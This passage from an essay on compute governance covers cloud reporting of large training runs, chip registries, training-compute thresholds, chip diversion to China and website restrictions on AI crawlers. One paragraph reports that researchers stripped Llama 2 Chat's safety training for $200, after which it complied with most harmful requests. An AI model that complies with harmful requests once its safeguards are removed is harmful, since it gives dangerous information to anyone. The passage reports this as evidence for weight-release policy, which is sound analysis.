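Suppose a law requires cloud companies to report any customer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company would check who the customer is and who owns it. For billing, it already records how many chips the customer rents, of which type and for how long, so it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have carried out. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume, performs about 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 would take some 94 million chip-hours.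 At the price they use, $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $520 million. (They give a figure of at least $100 million, but they calculated it for a run one-fifth as large.) The company could alert the regulator when the customer had used, say, half of the 94 million chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Other signs can help distinguish training from inference. A cluster that serves a chatbot constantly exchanges traffic with users over the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. Ansari describes software that used measurements such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody had systematically tested it against customers who were trying to disguise their work.

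Ansari thinks billing records could be used now and expects identity checks to need only some further engineering. But each cloud company sees only its own customers, so a developer could divide its work among several companies and stay below the threshold at each. Google and Meta train models on machines they own, so no outside cloud company can report them. A law would have to make the developers themselves report, as the 2023 executive order did. Sastry and colleagues add that the regulator would hold commercial and strategic secrets, which would make it a target for spies.

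### Allocation

Allocation means changing who gets compute in order to influence who builds AI systems, which ones they build, and when. A government that wants more AI research on climate or public health can fund computing time for projects in those fields. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and a similar British programme aim to provide compute to researchers outside the large technology companies.

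Sastry and colleagues suggest using such grants to speed up protective technologies so that they exist before the threats they are meant to counter. For example, a government could subsidise AI systems for cyberdefence and later pay for the compute that hospitals or small companies need to run them. But recipients need staff who can use the compute. Giving out credits with existing cloud companies is quicker than building government machines, but it may strengthen the companies whose dominance the government wanted to offset.

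A government can also allocate compute by withholding it, as the United States does with its export controls. In a more ambitious version, one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and hold them in a reserve. The authors imagine a review every six months. If officials decided that AI was advancing faster than society could adapt, they might fill only half of each order and keep the rest for at least another six months. They could later release more chips to speed up development. The authors are wary of this power, calling it "one that society rarely entrusts to policymakers".

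Sastry and colleagues also call allocation a blunt tool, because officials have to decide in advance who is likely to use compute well. Many users will do both useful and harmful work with the same chips.

### Enforcement

Enforcement is the capacity to prevent or respond to rule violations. An international chip registry could support it, although Sastry and colleagues list the registry under visibility. The manufacturer would give every AI chip an identifier that is difficult to copy or remove. Each company that resold a chip would have to report the transfer, and auditors would compare the registry with the chips they found in data centres. If a chip was missing, its last registered owner would have to explain where it had gone. The regulator could then fine or prosecute that owner, or block future deliveries to it.

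Secret factories would be unlikely to undermine the register, because advanced chips are hard to make. But it is still unclear how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip, and the system needs chip factories, assembly firms and cloud companies to cooperate. A register also shows only who has a chip, so proving that someone used it for a forbidden training run would take other evidence, such as a cloud company's records. The penalties also depend on an authority that can impose them. In the Malaysian case of November 2026, knowing where the chips were was of limited use to a government with few laws that applied to them.

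Sastry and colleagues also discuss building enforcement into the chips. A chip might stop working when its licence expires, connect to no more than a set number of other chips, or start a large training run only if several parties approve. They stress that such methods are "highly speculative". Two years later, Ansari still listed chips that count their own operations for a regulator among the ideas that need research, and cited an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

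### Why regulate development as well as deployment

Most product regulation deals with sale and use. A government can ban unsafe products or make manufacturers pay for harm. Sastry and colleagues expect AI laws to cover sale and use too, but they argue that rules on deployment alone would not protect against the most severe risks.

One reason is that a government could not find every deployment. Running one copy of a model takes relatively little compute, and anyone with the weights can pass them on. If the developer keeps the weights private, criminals or a foreign state may steal them, and neither is likely to obey a rule about use. By contrast, a large training run happens before any copies exist and needs a concentration of chips that is much easier to find.

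The other reason is that a small deployment can do great damage. A single user might obtain the design of a new pathogen from a model and share it widely. An unreleased model could also cause harm inside the company that developed it, where it may have access to private code and even its own weights. A regulator that watched only for large deployments, or for those in sensitive places such as power grids, would miss both cases. Sastry and colleagues add that fines and compensation work badly for the largest harms, because no company could pay for them afterwards. They therefore want some controls to apply in advance, and they consider compute the easiest input to track for that purpose.

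The argument gives a reason to add rules on development, but it does not show that those rules would be enough. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Afterwards the model complied with most requests for harmful information. Meta had tested the model for safety before releasing it, and no plausible limit on compute would have prevented such a cheap change. A regulator that oversees training would therefore also need some say over whether developers publish model weights and how well they protect unpublished ones.

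### Who would govern, for what end and for how long

Sastry and colleagues write that society could monitor and restrict the compute used for AI, "should it choose to do so". Their argument shows that AI can be governed this way but leaves open who will do it. They use "policymaker" for any "(ideally legitimate)" authority that can change rules or behaviour, including governments, coalitions of governments, standard-setting bodies and decision-makers at AI companies. In practice, the mechanisms depend on particular holders. Reporting depends on the large American cloud companies, and a chip registry depends on TSMC and therefore on Taiwan. The four properties also make control possible whatever its purpose, so a cloud company can exclude a political critic as easily as a customer who is trying to design a weapon.

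Sastry and colleagues warn that more central authority over compute carries serious risks, since powerful companies might turn regulators to their own ends and governments might suppress dissent. They say that control over computation was fairly widely distributed in 2024, although the supply of AI chips and large data centres was extremely concentrated. In a footnote, they observe that cloud companies did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". They compare these companies with social media platforms, which can and often do decide what people may say. They would prefer regulators to decide who gets access and cloud companies to carry out those decisions, because the companies profit from granting too much access. This would limit the companies' discretion by giving the state more power.

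Sastry and colleagues write that they differ significantly over which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. In their summary, Heim and colleagues warn that the tools that support safety can also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they add that "some things are better ungoverned". *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the excludability and concentration that help states and companies control compute also make it hard to establish a compute commons, meaning computing resources that a community pools and governs together. A commons is also more necessary under these conditions, because a resource that is easy to meter and deny tends to end up in private hands.

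The purpose of a control can also grow after a government adopts it, so someone who supports it for a limited purpose cannot count on it staying limited. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the American export controls as a "small yard, high fence", a strict barrier around a few products. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration moved within about two years from restricting China's access to a narrow range of products to regulating the spread of advanced models and large computing clusters worldwide. The essay argues that even the narrow aim turned out to require worldwide regulation, because a barrier around China does little if the chips are available in neighboring countries.

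Sastry and colleagues are cautious about how long compute will remain governable. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, and better chips reduce the cost of each operation. Developers will also be harder to detect if they learn to divide training among many small sites. Restrictions encourage targeted countries to build their own supply chains, which Sastry and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult but possible over time. They compare chips with uranium, another input that is hard to produce and possible to track, but do not claim that compute will stay as controllable.

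If a government cares about relative capability and wants to oversee the most advanced models at any given time, compute may remain useful, because those models will probably continue to need the largest clusters. If it cares about absolute capability and wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, the controls will weaken each year as that ability becomes cheaper to obtain. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance may determine when people obtain certain capabilities, and who gets them first, more than whether they obtain them at all. Society would then have to use the delay to prepare its defences.

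Sastry and colleagues discuss technical progress, evasion and the abuse of power as limitations, but they do not separately address a holder that stops enforcing. Something similar happened to the 2023 executive order, one of their main examples of compute governance in practice. As Ansari notes, a new administration revoked it in January 2025, less than a year after the paper appeared. Large clusters were no harder to detect, count or withhold by then.

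## Evidence on whether restricting compute restricts AI

Sastry and colleagues made their case in early 2024, before developers relied heavily on newer training methods and when the American export controls were little more than a year old. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the link they saw between compute and the best models. But Chinese developers have obtained far more compute than one would expect from the rules on chip sales alone, and the effect of the controls on their models is hard to measure.

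### Compute and capability since 2024

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

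ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log C + period + developer + ε

In this equation, y is the score and C is the training compute. The next two terms represent the methods available to everyone at the time and the developer's own efficiency, and ε represents factors specific to the model. Using ten times the compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69% with that increase and the same methods.

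Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the earliest period and 88% in the latest. Between those periods, the best models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But across all 809 models, compute explained just 32% of the differences in score. Even within one company, the most efficient models got about 40 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient. Compute is therefore much more useful for predicting who has the best model than for predicting what a small model can do.

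The data stop in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from the size of the network and the amount of text it processed, which leaves out reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

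*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested whether compute has a predictable effect in reinforcement learning too. The researchers trained a small model on maths problems with checkable answers, fitted a curve to the first 8,000 chip-hours and used it to predict the rest of a 16,000-hour run. Their best recipe scaled predictably, but the curve levels off, so a developer eventually gains little from more compute unless it changes the method. The experiments were also small compared with a run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 94 million chip-hours.

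Developers can also use more compute on inference, by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a question many times and choose among the answers. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run. Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with more inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, a regulator who looks only at training compute will underestimate what some models can do. But inference runs on the same chips as training, so a developer with too few chips must still serve fewer customers or give each one less reasoning.

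### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Their estimates differ widely. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the requirement had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their estimate covered pre-training, the early stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

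Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives fourfold and another twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

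The MIRI post instead measured catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. For each level, the author drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute used to reach it. The median line implies a sixteenfold reduction a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement implies sixtyfold. The author expected a reduction of about twentyfold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

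In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews these and other estimates and gives his best guess as tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He has little confidence in any of the numbers. Lines like MIRI's often rest on only a few models, and some studies using the method have produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Few developers publish how much compute they use after pre-training. Some also tune their models to raise scores on well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

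The table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16× | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $520 million. After three years, the same capability would cost $19 million if the compute it required fell by a factor of three each year, and $2.4 million if it fell by a factor of six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, which would lower the two figures to roughly $9 million and $1.1 million.

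Who benefits depends on where the gains come from. Ho points out that if methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved a millionfold between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explain much of the gain. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Distillation favours followers because it relies on a larger model that someone else has already built.

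Other gains favour whoever has the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and the advantage kept growing. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, at the amounts of compute typical of 2023. A developer limited to small runs would have gained much less from the switch. However, the researchers ran no experiments above 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances had also needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a shortage may also slow research on methods.

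### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the model's developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Ansari found no obligations attached to inference in the Act, in the revoked American order (which set its threshold at 10^26 operations), or in Britain's looser voluntary code.

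*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a group of models built for national control of AI, shows how a developer calculates the figure under the EU's guidelines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

For the main training stage of its larger model, the developer ran 128 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 1,021,968 seconds, or just under 12 days. Each chip can perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 85% of that speed, for a total of 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the EU threshold. The developer also counted its reinforcement learning, including 32 extra chips used only to score the model's answers. This way of counting compute can therefore cover newer forms of training, though the regulator must rely on the developer's own figures.

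If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could need only three years to match a model trained with 10^26 operations while staying well below the EU threshold. At a sixfold yearly rate, the new model would use less than a twentieth of the threshold. In either case, the law would presume that only the original model poses a systemic risk, even though the two are equally capable.

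The gap matters less for frontier developers, who also use the better methods and keep adding compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If that continued, a developer that used 10^26 operations now would use about 1.25 × 10^28 in three years, more than a thousand times the EU threshold. A fixed threshold would therefore still catch the most advanced models, but it would miss some developers who later match today's models with less compute.

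A legislature could lower the threshold each year to keep covering a particular capability, but the rule would then apply to more and more small developers. Or it could raise the threshold to follow the frontier and stop covering older capabilities. Ansari recommends using thresholds only as a first screen, and most of the researchers he cites want to combine them with tests of what a model can do. Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable for a threshold to be much use.

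Proposals for international agreements also differ on where to set the limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22, while the most permissive would prohibit it only above 10^27. At sixfold a year, the thousandfold difference between the two limits equals just under four years of progress.

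### How much compute Chinese developers have obtained

China is the main test of whether a government can keep compute from a capable and well-funded buyer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the supply from each source and estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the AI compute that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

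| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips diverted illegally | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

On these figures, just over half of the compute available to Chinese developers came from diversion and foreign rental. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what China's models would need for training and use, and also reached 2.8 million. Its author calls the method partly guesswork and says both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

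Estimates of the number of diverted chips vary widely because nobody knows how many cases go undetected. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Part of its evidence came from listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls those data patchy and probably unreliable. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that up to 240,000 Nvidia chips have reached China since 2024, according to Business Today.

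Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains how its researchers reached their own median estimate of 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 were diverted. The researchers assumed that such sources reveal about a quarter of the total, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. They then made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, and combined the two estimates.

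These figures support one another less than they seem to. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for its estimate of sales. Epoch AI based its other estimate on an alleged total, almost nine tenths of which came from the prosecution of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and a case concerning Megaspeed. Courts had not tested most of the allegations. Trade statistics provide some separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

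Rented compute is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure adds up the rentals revealed by journalists and company statements. The upper figure is the world's rentable compute minus what the leading American developers need, which is the most that Chinese companies could rent. King thinks the real amount is probably close to the lower figure.

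The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh cites these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* and gives no range. ChinaTalk's numbers already imply a share of 36%. The estimates probably differ because they use different dates and counting methods, and the November 2026 rule could make both obsolete.

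Diversion is illegal, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the rentals as perfectly legal, even in data centres inside the United States. BIS disputes that view. Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years. The largest part of the shortfall in American controls therefore came from what the rules covered, or what people believed they covered, and a smaller part came from evasion.

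A rented chip may also be worth less to its user than an owned one, mainly because the American government can have access to it cut off. The government can't do this to diverted chips once they arrive in China, but their owners can't count on Nvidia for repairs. The delay in communicating over long distances seems to be less of a problem for rented chips than ChinaTalk suggests. It doubts that Chinese developers can use foreign data centres for large training runs, but chips in the same building exchange results with one another, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and data.

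### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose Malaysian arm was mentioned in the earlier discussion of chip ownership, shows how little a government may know about a single buyer. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, though its model allows that none were.

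According to Business Today, the Institute for Progress estimates that Megaspeed has been renting about 86,000 processors to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. If both figures are right, Chinese companies had access to every chip that Nvidia found. Few people dispute that Megaspeed rented out chips on a large scale, but nobody has proved the alleged diversion.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia stopped supplying it, according to Raj, in *Explained*. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's cutoff. Even then it cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, did not state in the rule that any diversion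 took place. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reported that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of one of its own units erroneous.

Sastry and colleagues expected concentration to make chips easy to trace. In this case the seller had detailed records and could inspect the sites, but where 50,000 processors had gone remained in dispute. Nvidia could stop its sales at once, while the government took much longer to ban them. Neither step recovered the chips Megaspeed already had.

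### Shortage and the lag behind American models

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have publicly named access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. Executives have reasons to say this, since it may excuse a disappointing product or help win subsidies, and Feith himself regards compute as a decisive American advantage.

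The behaviour of Chinese developers also suggests that they are short of compute. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the company nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Prices are stronger evidence. Epoch AI notes that diverted chips could sell for one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charged, and nobody would pay that if the same chips were easy to get legally. The controls have at least made compute more expensive for Chinese buyers.

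Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. ChinaTalk puts China's total at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 million for OpenAI. China's total is considerably higher if rented chips are included.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to American ones. Ho observes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, within months and with less training compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concluded that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap and could innovate close to the frontier. Kimi K3 narrowed it further but still ranked below the leading models.

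A gap of months may sound like proof that compute hardly matters, but that doesn't follow. Suppose two developers use equally good methods and one has r times as much compute. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency improves by a factor of h, then

lag in years = ln(r) / ln(g × h)

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so r, the ratio between them, is about 7. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency improving threefold to sixfold, China's lag is seven to nine months. King expects China to own less than a twentieth as much compute as the United States in 2026, and a twentyfold gap gives a lag of 11 to 13 months. Because the field moves so fast, even a very large disadvantage in compute causes only a short delay. If compute stopped growing and efficiency improved threefold a year, the sevenfold disadvantage would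 cause a lag of about 22 months.

The calculation assumes that national totals reflect the size of each country's largest training runs, which they may not. It also shows only that a lag of this length is consistent with a shortage of compute. Attributing the lag to export controls would require knowing how much compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls.

Chinese AI firms might have trailed American ones even without restrictions on compute, partly because they have less money. The six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have bought as many chips as American firms even in an open market. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan lists access to capital, along with compute, as a constraint. He adds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics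 than about building the most capable general model, so part of the gap may be a choice.

In Akimitsu's data for 2025, American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 leading models. The rest of the world released 17, although most wealthy countries could buy American chips freely. The comparison is rough, but access to chips is evidently not enough to put a country near the frontier, and a country can get close to it without free access, as China has.

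Open publication also complicates the comparison, because developers anywhere can study a published model or distil from it, which shortens the lag even if the supply of chips does not change. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, and by March 2026 Luong had counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

A better test would compare the lag before and after October 2022 or a particular rule change. This comparison is difficult because Chinese firms bought chips in advance, and for a year after the first controls they could legally buy versions only slightly worse than the restricted ones. The United States also changed its rules repeatedly. The evidence supports the conclusion that the controls raised the cost of compute in China and probably contributed to a lag of months, but it is too weak to establish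 how many of those months the controls account for.

### Finding data centres and scattered training runs

Outsiders can still find and measure the largest sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute with no power to inspect facilities, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

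It is much harder to learn who uses a data centre. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none would say. King knew of no provider that gave the figure to the American government. For most of the period since 2022, nobody required the companies to disclose it.

Efficiency gains will also make the sites smaller. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years about 740 H100s, drawing a little under one megawatt, could produce in 58 days a model as capable as one that now takes 20,000 of them. At the sixfold rate it would take 93 chips, or about a dozen eight-chip machines, which would fit in an ordinary office building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors who want to detect training at a given level of capability must monitor more compute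 over time, or a very large amount from the start.

A developer might also divide a run among many sites. This is difficult in ordinary training because the chips must constantly exchange results. It is easier in reinforcement learning, where separate machines can each generate and score answers and only occasionally need an updated copy of the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. The company did so openly, so the example shows that the method works but provides little evidence about whether anyone could hide a much larger run.

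Scattering training across many clusters is harder when a rule covers smaller clusters. The American executive order required cloud companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, which would have left very large clusters below the limit. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would monitor anything larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. Completing a run of 10^26 operations within a year would take about 670 such clusters, even if dividing the work didn't slow it down, and all of them would have to be kept secret. Three years later, the same capability would take about 25 clusters if efficiency had improved threefold a year, and only three or four if it had improved sixfold a year.

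## Who holds data, and how far data can be withheld

A developer that hid its training on small, scattered clusters would still need data. Sastry and colleagues gave all data a single rating, but a holder's ability to withhold data depends on whether others already have copies. A newspaper can refuse developers its future articles, but it cannot recall those they have already downloaded. A data holder therefore has power over new data it keeps supplying and data it has never released, but almost none over old copies.

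### Open web text

Millions of owners hold the text of the open web. The nearest thing to a central store is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied billions of pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Developers clean these copies and keep the parts they want. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that datasets made this way supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's Llama.

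Developers and archives collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A site owner who objects can publish a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should not fetch, but a crawler can ignore it. The owner can also forbid crawling or AI training in the site's terms of service. Most crawlers ignore these terms, although the terms may help the owner in court.

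Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced how such refusals spread. They selected the roughly 4,000 web domains that contributed the most text to three widely used public datasets (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), plus 10,000 domains at random. They used archived pages to reconstruct each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service, month by month, from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the three datasets came from domains that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, 5 to 7% did. Among the largest sources, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google gave site owners names they could list in robots.txt to refuse AI training. Restrictions in terms of service applied to a further group of sites and covered 45% of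 C4, but they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

The shortage for any single developer was smaller than these figures, because a domain counted as restricted if it barred even one crawler. Among C4's largest domains, those that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, those that barred Anthropic 13.3%, and those that barred Meta 4.1%. The restrictions also did not take away text already collected in the datasets. C4 comes from a Common Crawl copy from April 2019, and people had downloaded each of the three datasets at least 100,000 times.

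Restrictions have since become common on popular sites, though later studies count sites rather than tokens, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% fully barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, 9.5% barred Common Crawl's crawler, and 4.0% barred Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% barred GPTBot. So did 55.4% of the news outlets that a rating service considered highly factual, compared with 3.7% of those it rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler by May 2025, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites.

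The effect on training data is harder to see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, came from pages that now bar Common Crawl. Developers still have those tokens but cannot collect newer text from the same pages without ignoring the owners' wishes. In FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, the share of text that a model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. The later period includes more than a year before most of the restrictions were imposed, so its average could hide a recent decline. The share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, but restrictions may not have caused the fall.

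Instructions to crawlers withhold data only if the crawlers obey them. Research cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did. Others are less reliable, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites a finding that crawlers obey stricter instructions less often. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the American company Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler, using crawlers that hid their identity and changed networks. Perplexity disputed the account.

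### Cloudflare's power to block

Cloudflare can block crawlers as well as document such behaviour, because its machines stand between its customers' websites and their visitors and can turn a crawler away before its request reaches the site. Cloudflare (2025) put its share at 20% of the web, while *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) says that it routes over 16% of global internet traffic. Website owners are too scattered to bargain with AI developers, but Cloudflare can refuse access on behalf of many of them at once.

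In September 2024 Cloudflare gave customers a one-click way to block AI crawlers, and more than a million had chosen it by July 2025. Cloudflare then began asking the owner of every new site whether to allow these crawlers, and announced the change as blocking by default. Owners had a commercial reason to refuse, because search engines send visitors in return for the pages they copy, while AI companies send very few. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 on how many pages each company's crawler fetched for every visitor the company sent to a site. The figure was about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic.

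Google was the difficult case because it uses the same crawler to collect pages for its search engine and for AI training, so blocking the crawler would remove a site from Google's results. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would nevertheless block Google's crawler, and similar crawlers from Apple and Microsoft, on the sites of customers who had chosen to block training. The change was due on 15 September, and site owners could opt out.

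On that date, Cloudflare introduced a milder setting, described in *Have it both ways* (2026). It lets the three companies' crawlers fetch pages for search, while the site uses its robots.txt file to request that the text not be used for AI training. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reported that Cloudflare would move customers who already blocked training onto this setting, and that Microsoft could not yet receive the request. To qualify, the companies had to meet several conditions or commit to meeting them by a deadline, including a public assurance that refusing training would not lower a site's search ranking. A site owner can still block these crawlers completely, but loses search traffic by doing so. Under the new setting, Google still gets a copy of the page, and the owner depends on Google to keep its word about how it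 uses that copy.

Cloudflare also narrowed its recommended settings, which now block AI training only on new sites that carry advertising and allow it on all others. In its September announcement, Cloudflare said that 17% of website owners restrict AI training and that fewer than 1% block search crawlers. If the 17% refers to Cloudflare's own customers, and those customers run a fifth of all sites, its controls keep training crawlers away from only 3% or 4% of the web. The affected text is probably more valuable than that share suggests, because good news sites refuse most often. Cloudflare could increase the share by changing a setting, but it could not recover pages that developers had already copied.

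### Platforms, publishers and books

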